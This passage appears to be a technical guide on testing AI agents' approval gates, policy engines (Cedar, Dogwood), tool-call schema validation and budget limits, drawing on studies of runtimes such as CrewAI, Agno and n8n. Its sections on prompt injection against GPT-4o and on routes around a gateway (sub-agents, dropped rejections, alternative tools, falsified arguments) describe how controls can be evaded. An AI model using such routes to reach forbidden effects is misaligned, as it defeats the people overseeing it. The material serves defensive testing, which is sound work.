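Deng and colleagues read the effects from the business state, such as whether an order in the shop's database is now cancelled. They don't use a language model as a judge or count the agent's closing message as evidence. Checking only the final state would miss a payment that the agent makes and then takes back, because the balance would be unchanged. A log of payments would show both transactions.

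When an approved action was missing, they copied the state the run had reached and executed the action there. If it worked, the action had still been possible and the agent had not done it. Without this check, an agent would seem to have forgotten to cancel an order that the tool couldn't cancel because it had already shipped.

### Results for the models

In the first experiment, no code enforced the decisions. Each model received the shop's policy, the customer's records, the exact action proposed and the conversation up to the decision. The test environment executed whatever call the model made next. The tools came from the retail part of τ-bench, but Deng and colleagues wrote the approval cases.

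| Model | Approved cases completed | Cases with a denied effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

In all seven failures, the agent left approved work unfinished. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked again about the second. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. Claude lost track of an approved exchange when the conversation continued between the approval and the action. One of the seven is arguably correct behaviour, because GPT-6.1-Sol had found a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it.

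Each model also ran 24 further pairs that added pressure to go ahead, such as a customer who needed the order urgently or an old, broader consent still in the conversation. The models prevented the denied effect in all 72 rejected runs and finished the work in all 72 approved runs. Together with the main panel, these results suggest that current models rarely override a clear denial, though zero failures in a few hundred runs can't rule out a low failure rate. None of the cases contained an attack, and Deng and colleagues chose them to look for failures, so the completion rate doesn't estimate how often models would finish the work in ordinary use.

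They also repeated the approved cases under five versions of the prompt, and 68 of the 3,300 runs ended with work unfinished. One version added a ledger, a running list of what the person had approved and what the agent had already done. With it, each of the three models completed all 150 of its runs. GPT-6.1-Sol had completed 142 on the same 30 tasks with the original prompt. Another version, which restated the exact action, also brought GPT-6.1-Sol to 150, but Claude completed only 144 with it. The gains come from very few tasks and could be due to chance, and Deng and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

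### Results for the runtimes

Deng and colleagues tested the runtimes with the model's proposals held fixed, so the runtime was responsible for any approved call that went missing. The largest loss was in CrewAI, where a person's feedback attaches to a workflow step and a later step can depend on the answer. Version 1.15.37 failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions.

The fault appeared when a run paused at a point where parallel branches rejoin, or where a router picks the next step. CrewAI saved the approval and the business data correctly, but after the pause it had lost the record that the approved branch was still waiting, so it never scheduled the step. Deng and colleagues fixed this in a copy of the code, and all 672 actions then completed.

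CrewAI also respected all 672 rejections, so a suite that tested only denials would have missed that it lost half of the approved work. The runs repeat 42 proposals from 20 customers under many combinations of settings, and the 50% figure depends on how many of those combinations reach the faulty code. It therefore doesn't measure how often CrewAI's users would lose approved work.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), version 2.14.0, lost approvals in a different way. In three tasks, the model proposed cancelling two orders and the person approved both. ADK cancelled both orders when the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate replies. When a single reply contained both approvals, it cancelled only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. A test that checks only whether a cancellation happened would miss this, so the assertion has to list every expected effect. When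 Deng and colleagues replayed saved proposals through LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, neither framework lost an approval. Both had failed Khan's pause probe, so a framework can pass one of these tests and still fail the other.

In Agno, another agent framework, denied actions went ahead. In one test with simulated banking tools, a person approved a transfer, then withdrew the approval in a follow-up message and approved a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the message, in all four runs with each model. In another test, the approval was valid only if a certain reserve remained in the account. A second payment then used up part of the reserve, and Agno made the transfer anyway, again in four runs out of four. Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, so these figures can't be used to compare the models.

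This happened because Agno kept the pending approval in a separate object, which new text in the conversation didn't change. So a supervisor should withdraw an approval for the refund agent through the approval system, not the chat. Immediately before the commit point, the runtime should also check that the approval still stands and that its conditions still hold. A test can approve the $140, block the payment tool just before its commit point, withdraw the approval, then release the tool and check that no money moves.

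### Results for public workflows

The third experiment used n8n, a tool for building automated workflows by connecting steps in a diagram. Thousands of these workflows are public, and Deng and colleagues picked 100 whose approval paths looked interpretable. They replaced the outside services with stand-ins that record requests, then ran each workflow from its approval step onward, once with Approve and once with Reject.

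Only 59 of the 100 pairs gave a usable comparison. In 33 pairs, the runs didn't finish. In two more, the protected action didn't happen even after Approve, so its absence after Reject would have been meaningless. Another six weren't comparable under the stated policy. In 55 of the 59 usable pairs, the agent respected the rejection, and in the other four it carried out the action anyway.

Three of the four waited for the person to respond, then, without checking which button the person had pressed, sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production or published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the record's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

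All four had passed a check that the source contained an approval step. That check is quick and finds workflows with no gate, but only the paired run shows whether anything depends on the person's answer. Because Deng and colleagues selected the workflows, four in 59 is weak evidence of how common the fault is among public workflows.

When a pair fails, the developer still has to find the fault. Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the decision, the model's call, the runtime's dispatch and the effect, in that order, to find the first mismatch. If the person approved but the model never made the call, the problem is in the prompt or in how the runtime presents unfinished work. If the model made the call but the runtime never dispatched it, the developer can check the scheduler. An effect after a rejection suggests that a step doesn't read the decision or that an old approval is still in force.

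### Standing rules in a policy engine

A team can enforce a permanent ban with a policy engine, a program that allows or denies each proposed call according to written rules. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, includes one. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, agents reach their tools through a gateway, which checks each request against the rules before the tool runs. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, or in Dogwood, a newer extension of Cedar.

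With shortened names, some of the refund agent's rules could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete_customer", resource);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call. Cedar reaches a decision in three steps:

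1. If any `forbid` rule matches the request, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

A refund of $60 passes at step 2. A refund of $140 matches no rule and fails at step 3. This is too strict for the shop, because these two rules don't account for approvals. The deletion fails at step 1.

Without the `forbid` rule, the deletion would still fail at step 3. The rule matters when someone changes the others. Suppose a developer trying to get a new tool working adds `permit (principal, action, resource);`, which allows everything. The agent could then delete customers if the shop had relied on default denial, but the `forbid` rule still prevents it. A test can confirm this by adding the broad rule on purpose. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, the shop can also use it to stop an action in an emergency. In an AWS tutorial, one rule permits refunds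 under $500 and a second forbids all refunds, which stops refunds without changing the first rule.

AWS reports having proved that Cedar's decision procedure denies requests by default, gives `forbid` rules precedence over `permit` rules, and reaches the same decision regardless of the order of the rules. A team can therefore concentrate on its own rules and on whether the gateway enforces them.

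*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that combines fixed rules with human approval. The gate applies the deny rules first, then the allow rules, and sends only the remaining actions to a person, so a person never gets to approve a forbidden action. If the rules forbid `delete_customer`, a test can submit a forged or mistaken approval for it and check that the customer is still there.

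An error in a rule can remove its protection. When Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for instance because the request lacks a field the rule reads, it skips that rule and decides using the others. Suppose a `forbid` rule blocks refunds whose reason is "goodwill", and the model leaves out the reason. Cedar skips the rule, and a $60 refund goes through under the `permit` rule. Cedar's designers chose this so that one faulty rule couldn't block every request in a working application. Checking the rules against the tools' schemas catches many such errors in advance, but a test should still send requests with optional fields missing.

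The gateway can also record its decisions without enforcing them, a setting AgentCore calls `LOG_ONLY`. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two levels of this setting. Applying it to a single new rule is a useful trial, because AWS counts the requests on which the rule would have changed the decision. If it is applied to the whole engine, no rule blocks anything. A test that only reads the rules or the logged decisions would still pass, so the test has to send a forbidden call through the gateway and then check the shop's data. Rule changes also take a few seconds to apply, so a test that runs immediately after one may be testing the old rules.

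### Comparing old and new rules

The tool Cedar Analysis can compare two sets of rules over every possible request, whereas ordinary tests try only a handful. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, it translates each set into a logical formula for everything that set allows, and a solver then searches for a request on which the two formulas disagree. For each kind of action, the tool reports whether the new rules are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other denies. AWS says that an "equivalent" result holds for all requests and that any reported difference corresponds to at least one real request.

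A small change in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows why this is useful. A shop allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except orders that include limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only when the order is also for more than 200 items. The edit adds a restriction to the text, and a reviewer could easily take it for a stricter rule. If q is the quantity and L means that the order includes a limited-edition product, then:

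```
before:         q >= 50 and not L
after:          q >= 50 and not (L and q > 200)
newly allowed:  L and 50 <= q <= 200
```

An order for 73 limited-edition items was blocked before the change and gets the discount after it. The comparison reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the change didn't alter. Two reasonable tests, one with 300 limited-edition items and one with 73 ordinary items, would miss the problem because each would give the same result before and after the change.

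The comparison also finds rules that have become too strict. In another AWS example, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing application into three for readability, and one of the three forbids access to private photos. The verdict is "less permissive" because owners can no longer open their own private photos. A release check could therefore block any change without an "equivalent" verdict until a reviewer accepts the difference.

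Comparing two rule sets can't show whether either one matches what the shop wants. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 is denied. Tests at $499, $500 and $501 would reveal the mistake, but comparing the rule with an identical copy would only show that the two are equivalent.

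AgentCore runs some of these checks itself when someone adds or changes a rule. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two settings. The strict one checks the rule together with all existing ones and rejects it if the result is too permissive, too restrictive or without effect. The more lenient one checks only that the rule fits the tools' schemas. Either would reject a new rule about a tool that doesn't exist, but renaming a tool doesn't trigger the checks because the rule itself hasn't changed. If a developer renames `delete_customer` to `remove_customer`, the old `forbid` rule no longer matches it, and only default denial still protects the customers.

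### Rules about earlier actions

Plain Cedar considers one request at a time, so it can't express the shop's main rule, that an approval must come before a large refund. Dogwood adds conditions on what has already happened in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. Adapted to the shop, it would look roughly like this:

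```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    input.order:  context.input.order,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true } };
```

This ties the approval to the order and the amount, as the refund agent's approval condition requires, but it doesn't limit how often the agent may use the approval. A second refund of $140 on the same order within the hour would pass under the same approval, so the shop would need another condition that counts refunds. A test that proposes the same refund twice after one approval would show whether that condition is missing.

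These rules also behave differently when calls run in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from AWS in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, it denies the third. The two rules differ by one word and give the same result when the calls run one after another, so a test has to send the calls at the same time to distinguish them.

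Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on history, according to InfoQ, so the automatic comparison can't cover the approval rule. Moving this rule into the policy engine enforces it outside the agent's code, but the team still needs tests to find out what an edit to the rule has changed.

### Prohibitions in the prompt

The shop could instead write "never delete a customer" in the agent's prompt. AWS argues that this is unsafe because a model can make mistakes and an attacker can plant instructions in the material it reads. The argument is plausible, but AWS sells the alternative and offers no measurements comparing the two approaches.

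Deng and colleagues' results support the argument less than one might expect, because the models in their tests respected all 300 rejections even though no code enforced them. But nobody was trying to trick those models. In many of the AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues checked, a planted instruction succeeded against GPT-4o, an older model. That situation is more relevant to a shop that handles messages from strangers.

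Tests can also establish more about a rule in the gateway than about one in the prompt. A gateway rule gives the same answer to the same request, at least if it doesn't depend on history, so one test per case is enough. When the rule changes, the comparison tool can also cover every request. The effect of a prompt edit can be seen only in live runs, and some doubt remains however many of them are clean.

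An enforced rule covers only the calls that pass through the gateway, and it checks them using only the information it receives. In one of AWS's examples, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model fills in. If the model wrongly gives a recent date, the rule allows a refund on an old order. AWS points out that another of its rules takes the customer's tier from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. The shop's test should send an old order with a recent date and check that the refund tool compares the date with the shop's own records.

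Prompts remain useful for rules that depend on judgment, such as when to ask for a photo of the damage. Telling the model what it may not do also keeps it from wasting steps on calls that the gateway will refuse. AgentCore does something similar by showing the model a list of tools that omits those the rules would always deny. The check on the call itself is still necessary because Llama sometimes invented tool names in Khan's tests, contrary to AWS's claim that a model can't attempt to call a tool that it doesn't know exists.

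### Four ways to reach a forbidden effect

A suite should try to bring about each forbidden effect by more than one route. For the ban on deleting customers and for a rejected refund, the basic tests are:

| Route | Set-up | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | A scripted model calls `delete_customer` on its first turn | The customer's record is unchanged, and the trace contains the refusal |
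| Call by a sub-agent | The main agent hands the task to a second agent, which makes the call | The same |
| Call after a summary | The supervisor rejects a refund, the runtime shortens the conversation to a summary that omits this, and the model proposes the refund again | No payment without a new approval |
| Another tool | The model uses a different tool that can produce the same result | The customer's record is unchanged |

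The direct call has to come from a scripted model, because a live model will rarely call a tool that isn't in its list. The test also needs a counterpart to the approved run, or it could pass only because the connection to the tools is down. The suite can replace the ban with a `permit` rule in a disposable copy of the shop and check that the same call deletes the customer.

A sub-agent is an agent to which the main agent passes part of a task. If it has its own connection to the tools, the gateway never receives its calls. Rules that depend on earlier actions need extra care because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A sub-agent that starts a new session begins with an empty history, so the count toward a refund limit would restart from zero. AWS also states that these rules don't control requests from a gateway to targets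 in another account or region. In Deng and colleagues' banking tests, the problem with delegation was that approved work went missing after a hand-off to a specialist agent. This happened in none of GPT-6.1-Sol's 16 runs, one of DeepSeek's and seven of Claude's, so a delegation test should also check that the permitted part of the task gets done.

Runtimes summarise long conversations because a model can read only a limited amount of text. The fixed ban doesn't depend on the conversation, so a summary can't weaken it. A summary may drop a supervisor's rejection, however, so the rejection is safe only if the approval system stores it. Deng and colleagues always gave the models the full history, so their 300 respected rejections are not evidence that rejections survive summarising. The test should use a handwritten summary that omits the rejection, which is more reliable than waiting for a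 model to produce one. It should also include two proposals of $70, which would get past a gate that checks only the amount.

Another tool that can produce the denied effect is the hardest route to cover, because someone has to think of it. AgentCore treats each tool as a separate action, so a rule about `delete_customer` doesn't cover an `update_customer` tool that can overwrite every field with blanks, or a general database tool. Deng and colleagues found no denied effects in the ten pairs where the model had an alternative route, but those models had just read an explicit rejection. A scripted model can take the alternative route every time. The assertion should compare the customer's whole record with a copy from before the run, because a check that the record still exists would pass even if every field were blank.

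## Schema validity: tool calls checked against JSON Schema

The approval and denial rules use a call's arguments, so they depend on the refund agent's schema condition to keep malformed calls from executing. Tool schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, the text format models use for tool calls.

### The refund tool's schema

A schema for `issue_refund` could look like this:

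```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order":  { "type": "integer" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 2000 }
  },
  "required": ["order", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Words such as `type` and `required` are keywords, and each one adds a constraint. The call must contain a whole-number order and an amount between one cent and $2,000. The last line forbids any other field. A validator, a program that checks data against a schema, would give these results:

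| Arguments | Result |
|---|---|
| `{"order": 5512, "amount": 140}` | valid |
| `{"order": 5512, "amount": "140"}` | invalid, text instead of a number |
| `{"order": 5512}` | invalid, no amount |
| `{"order": 5512, "amount": -140}` | invalid, below the minimum |
| `{"order": 5512, "amount": 140, "note": "kettle"}` | invalid, unknown field |
| `{"order": 5512, "amount": 1400}` | valid, although the kettle cost $140 |

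### Validation and constrained decoding

A runtime can let the model write a tool call without constraints, then validate it against the schema. If validation fails, the runtime sends back an error and the model can try again. This works with any model, but each retry requires another model call.

Constrained decoding stops the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. A model writes one token at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure as a loop:

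1. The decoder, the code that picks the next token, works out how far the text has got in the schema.
2. It computes a mask that marks each token as allowed or forbidden.
3. The model computes its probabilities, and the mask removes the forbidden tokens.
4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.
5. The loop repeats until the decoder picks the token that ends the output.

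Suppose the model has written `{"order": 5512, "amount": ` and the next token is due. With made-up probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `140` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `14` | 0.08 | yes | 0.20 |
| `$` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| `1` | 0.02 | yes | 0.05 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have started with a quotation mark and written the amount as text. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40, makes them add up to 1 again.

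Numeric limits are harder to enforce because the decoder has to keep track of the digits already written. After `140`, another zero gives 1400, which the schema allows, but a second gives 14000, which exceeds the maximum. Some decoders don't support such limits.

### How many schemas the decoders support

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas in ten sets, including function signatures, Kubernetes configuration files and schemas from public GitHub projects. They tested four open-source decoders and OpenAI's and Google's services, but left out the easiest and hardest GitHub sets.

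Declared coverage is the number of schemas a system accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the number of those schemas for which the output then passes a validator. An ideal measure would show whether a decoder allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows, but most schemas allow infinitely many.

| System | Function signatures, valid output | Large GitHub schemas, accepted | Large GitHub schemas, valid output |
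|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a decoder | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | under 1% | – |

The large schemas have 100 to 500 fields. The open-source decoders ran with a very small Llama model and the commercial services with their own models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Each system had one attempt per schema and a time limit, which Outlines often exceeded.

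Of these sets, function signatures are the closest to tool calls, and the systems differed little on them. A team with tools as simple as `issue_refund` could use any of the systems. On the large schemas, the systems differed in how often and how they failed. OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted the most schemas but produced valid output for only 41% of those it accepted.

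Geng and colleagues found the same pattern with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples in 45 categories. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid example in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

A rejected schema is easier to catch than an ignored constraint, because the error appears as soon as someone tries to use the tool. An ignored constraint goes unnoticed until a model violates it. The runtime should therefore validate every call, even when the provider uses constrained decoding.

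These figures are from January 2025, and support may have improved since. dottxt, the company behind Outlines, now claims in *Supported JSON Schema Features* that its products support most of the standard and reject anything they can't handle. But *ExtractBench* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still supported only part of JSON Schema. It concluded that their structured output modes can't yet reliably replace a schema in the prompt when the schema is large or deeply nested.

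### Exceptions in the providers' documentation

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies constrained decoding to tool calls. It promises arguments that match the schema and tool names that exist, with "no need to validate and retry tool calls". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* is more cautious and lists three cases in which output may not match:

- The model refuses the request for safety reasons.
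- The output reaches its token limit and breaks off.
- A value from a fixed list comes back with different capitals.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also warns about refusals and truncated output.

Truncated output could make the refund agent issue the wrong amount. Suppose the output breaks off after `{"order": 5512, "amount": 14`. Some parsers repair incomplete JSON by adding the missing brace, which would turn this into a valid refund of $14. The runtime should therefore check why the model stopped before reading the arguments. Order also matters when the model's capitalization differs from the schema's. If the refund tool had a list of allowed reasons, the runtime would first correct the capitalization to match the list, then validate the arguments, then apply the approval rule, so that every check reads the arguments the tool will receive.

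The providers also support different keywords. Anthropic's API rejects strict schemas that contain `minimum` or `maximum`, so it would reject the refund schema above. OpenAI accepts both keywords, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned. Google's *Structured outputs*, which covers final answers rather than tool calls, lists both as supported. Databricks' *Structured outputs* says that its services don't enforce certain size limits, such as `maxLength`.

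To use strict mode with Anthropic, the shop would have to send the model a simpler schema and check the $2,000 limit itself. Anthropic's code libraries do something similar for structured answers. Most of their helpers move unsupported limits into the field's description. Some then check the answer against the original schema, but at least one, a TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas, doesn't.

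The shop then has two versions of one schema, and a developer might edit only one. OpenAI recommends either generating the schema from the program's data types or adding a build rule that flags edits to either. For the refund agent, a test could remove the limits from the full schema and check that the result matches the schema sent to the model.

Strict mode doesn't cover every tool either. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request, with at most 24 optional fields between them, and rejects the setting for its built-in computer and browser tools. An agent with 21 tools may therefore need strict mode turned off for one of them. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats the model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator as one system for measurement, and a test suite's configuration record should likewise include each tool's strict setting.

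### Adding a required currency field

Suppose the shop starts selling in euros as well as dollars. A developer adds a currency to `issue_refund` and makes it required:

```
"currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"] }
"required": ["order", "amount", "currency"]
```

Every old call is now invalid because it has no currency field. A model that receives the new definition will probably fill in the field, but old calls remain in the prompt's examples, the test suite's scripted replies, queued retries and refunds waiting for approval. If a supervisor approves one of those refunds after the release, the runtime will try to execute a call that no longer matches the schema.

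Before the release, the suite can run all stored calls through the new schemas:

```
stored = calls_in(traces) + open_approvals + queued_retries

for call in stored:
    if call.tool not in new_schemas:
        report(call, "unknown tool")
    else:
        for error in validate(call.args, new_schemas[call.tool]):
            report(call, error)
```

For the kettle refund, the report would contain `issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140): currency is missing`. A failure in a finished trace shouldn't stop the release, because nobody will execute that call again, but it shows which examples and scripts need updating. A failure in an open approval or a queued retry should hold the release until the team resolves it. The runtime could add "USD" to old requests, as long as the supervisor sees the call with the currency included before approving it.

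Stored calls include only what the agent has done so far. If it has never refunded a fractional dollar amount, they won't show that changing the amount's type from `number` to `integer` would block a refund of $19.99. Calls generated at random from the old schema could show this. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of tool updates, used 55,003 generated calls to check its results.

### Changes that keep old calls valid

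*SchemaCaps* calls a change compatible if every old call stays valid. By this definition:

| Change to `issue_refund` | Compatible |
|---|---|
| Add a required field | no |
| Add an optional field | yes |
| Rename `amount` to `total` | no |
| Change `amount` from `number` to `integer` | no |
| Lower the maximum to $1,000 | no |
| Raise the maximum to $5,000 | yes |
| Allow a third currency | yes |

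The developer could therefore add the currency as an optional field, update the prompt and the scripts, wait until no old requests remain open, and then make the field required. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field, so the developer can make the currency optional only by letting the model write `null`. An old call with no currency field would fail that schema, so the runtime would need its own, more lenient version during the transition.

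Omitting an optional field can change what a tool call does without failing validation, a risk that required fields avoid. If a refund tool treats a missing currency as dollars and the model omits the currency for a euro order, the customer gets $140 instead of €140, and no check fails. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in GitHub's server for agents. When a call to create a repository omitted the privacy setting, version 1.3.0 made the repository public and version 1.4.0 made it private. Both versions accepted the call, so rolling back to 1.3.0 could expose code without causing an error. The suite can catch this by checking the call's effect, for instance that a refund on a euro order goes out in euros or not at all.

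Compatible changes can also give an agent more power. Raising the refund limit to $5,000 breaks no old calls, but the agent can now do more damage with a new one. In the *SchemaCaps* pilot on published tool servers, 14.5% of 580 compatible changes widened what the agent could do, by the paper's main measure. Two packages accounted for most of these changes, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. One of the packages had added local file paths to the arguments of 37 tools. A release check should therefore flag for a reviewer any change that adds a field or relaxes a limit, even if all stored calls pass.

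### Tool definitions that change without a release

If a tool comes from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, the server's operator can change the tool's definition at any time. The shop can detect this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the definition that changes if any part of it changes.

```
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = sorted_json([tool.name, tool.description, tool.input_schema])
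    return sha256(text)

for tool in server.list_tools():
    if fingerprint(tool) != approved.get(tool.name):
        block(tool)
```

The team stores the fingerprint when it reviews the tool. The runtime recomputes it at the start of each run and whenever the server sends a new list, and blocks the tool if the fingerprints differ. Sorting the fields first prevents a false alarm when the server only changes their order. The fingerprint includes the description because the model reads it when choosing a tool. A test can use a fake server that adds the currency field halfway through a run. The next refund call must then have no effect.

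The team has to store these fingerprints itself. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that the public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so changes to a tool don't appear there. The suite should also include a run in which the tool list fails to load, because servers can stop working. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

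A fingerprint can't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* gives the example of DBHub, a database server with a read-only mode. In that mode, version 0.22.2 let one call change the database, and version 0.22.6 rejected it. *ProbeID* (2026) looks for such differences by sending tools fixed test calls and comparing the answers over time. After 24 hours, the answers from four of 59 tools had changed, but three of those tools belonged to a weather server whose answers are supposed to change. The method suits tools that only read data. A payment tool would need a test account so the test calls don't move real money.

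### Assertions for tool calls

| Situation | Assertion |
|---|---|
| The suite loads the tool definitions | Each schema is itself valid, accepts a known good call and rejects a known bad one |
| Any run | Every executed call passes the full schema, including limits that the provider doesn't enforce |
| A scripted model sends an amount as text, leaves it out or adds a field | Nothing executes, and the error names the field and the problem |
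| A scripted model calls `refund_order`, which doesn't exist | Nothing executes, and the error states that the tool is unknown |
| The reply breaks off in the middle of a call | Nothing executes |
| The model sends an invalid $60 refund, then a corrected one | The shop pays $60 once |
| The model repeats the same invalid call | The run stops after three attempts and records the reason |

Faulty schemas are common. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that 5,574 of 46,280 schemas from public sources (12%) broke JSON Schema's own rules. Checking a schema against those rules doesn't catch every mistake, because validators normally ignore unknown keywords. If a developer misspells `required` as `requird`, the schema is still valid, but both fields become optional. Testing the schema with the known bad call, a refund with no amount, would reveal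 the mistake because the validator would accept the call.

The test for unknown tools is necessary even in strict mode. Llama invented tool names in Khan's live runs, and a later change of provider or settings could remove strict mode's protection. Red Hat also scores live agents on invalid arguments and non-existent tools, which measures how often the model makes these mistakes, whereas the assertions above require that none of them has an effect.

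The model uses the error message to correct the call, so "amount must be a number, got text" is more useful than "Invalid input". The limit on attempts is for cases where the model fails to correct the call. Without it, the refund agent could use all 20 of its steps repeating the same mistake.

### Valid calls with wrong values

A refund of $1,400 for a $140 kettle is wrong but fits the schema. *Chronicle* describes a trade whose quantity was also valid but wrong. Constrained decoding may even cause such errors. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format forbids commas. The model might write a zero in place of the comma and end up with 890000.

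Studies disagree on how constrained decoding affects overall accuracy. Geng and colleagues found small gains on three reasoning tasks, including a rise on school mathematics problems from 80.1% without it to between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Averaged across all models, first attempts were slightly less accurate in three of the four tasks. *ExtractBench* also found that accuracy can fall even when the output is valid. A team that turns on strict mode should therefore treat it as a change to the agent and repeat its live runs.

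Both OpenAI and Google warn that output can fit the schema and still be wrong, and Google advises developers to check the values in their own code. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores whether the values are correct as well as whether the output fits the schema, and notes that JSONSchemaBench didn't focus on the content.

JSON Schema can't do this for the refund agent, because the right limit depends on the order and the schema has no access to the shop's records. The runtime has to look up what the customer paid, which gives the suite another condition to test:

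```
Amount  if e[i] = effect(c, issue_refund, order, amount)
        then amount plus all earlier refunds on that order
        is at most what the customer paid for it
```

This would stop the $1,400 refund even if a supervisor had approved it by mistake, but it wouldn't stop the agent from refunding $60 for a scratch that the shop's policy values at $40. No approval rule applies to that amount either, so only tests of the model's own decisions can show how often it refunds too much.

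## Budget stops: 63 recorded overruns and the tests they suggest

The refund agent may spend $0.50 and take 20 steps per run. The runtime has to enforce both limits, because a model that keeps repeating a failing call may never stop by itself. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 public reports, dated 2023 to 2026, of agents in 21 open-source projects that ran up unintended costs. Like *Stop Means Stop*, the paper is a preprint by a single independent author who also offers a tool, in this case a Rust budget library.

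### The catalogue

Khan chose GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a spending limit or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their bug trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. In 63 of these, a user reported an actual overrun. The other 47 concern missing or broken limits: 28 acknowledgements by maintainers, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

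This method can show that overruns happen in many separate projects, but not how common they are. Khan picked projects partly because they had budget problems, and nobody knows how many runs their users completed without an overrun. The catalogue also leaves out closed products and losses not reported publicly. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without the budget keywords and found similar problems in 12. One person classified all the results of that check, mostly from titles and first comments.

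For the main catalogue, a second rater labelled each entry independently as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The two raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Given how often they used each label, chance alone would produce about 35% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

```
kappa = (observed - chance) / (1 - chance)
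      = (0.894 - 0.35) / (1 - 0.35)
      = 0.84
```

This is good agreement, but the count of 63 is based on different groups from these four labels. The raters had the most trouble separating unfixed bugs from feature requests, and Khan warns that the count depends on where one draws that line. Kappa for the causes of the overruns was only 0.44, which is moderate. That figure contradicts another passage of the preprint, which states that a single person assigned the causes and that no agreement figure exists.

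### Causes and losses

With that caution, retry loops are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries. Missing or wrong cost figures account for 22, prompts that grow from call to call for 13, the lack of a usable budget feature for 12, and delegation to several sub-agents for 11. The rest involve storage, images and settings that a framework silently ignored.

One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss. Another spent $235 in four days in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation. The developers fixed the loop two days after the report. Quick fixes are common in the catalogue, but Khan found no overrun that developers had prevented before it cost a user money, though a search for reported problems would be unlikely to find one.

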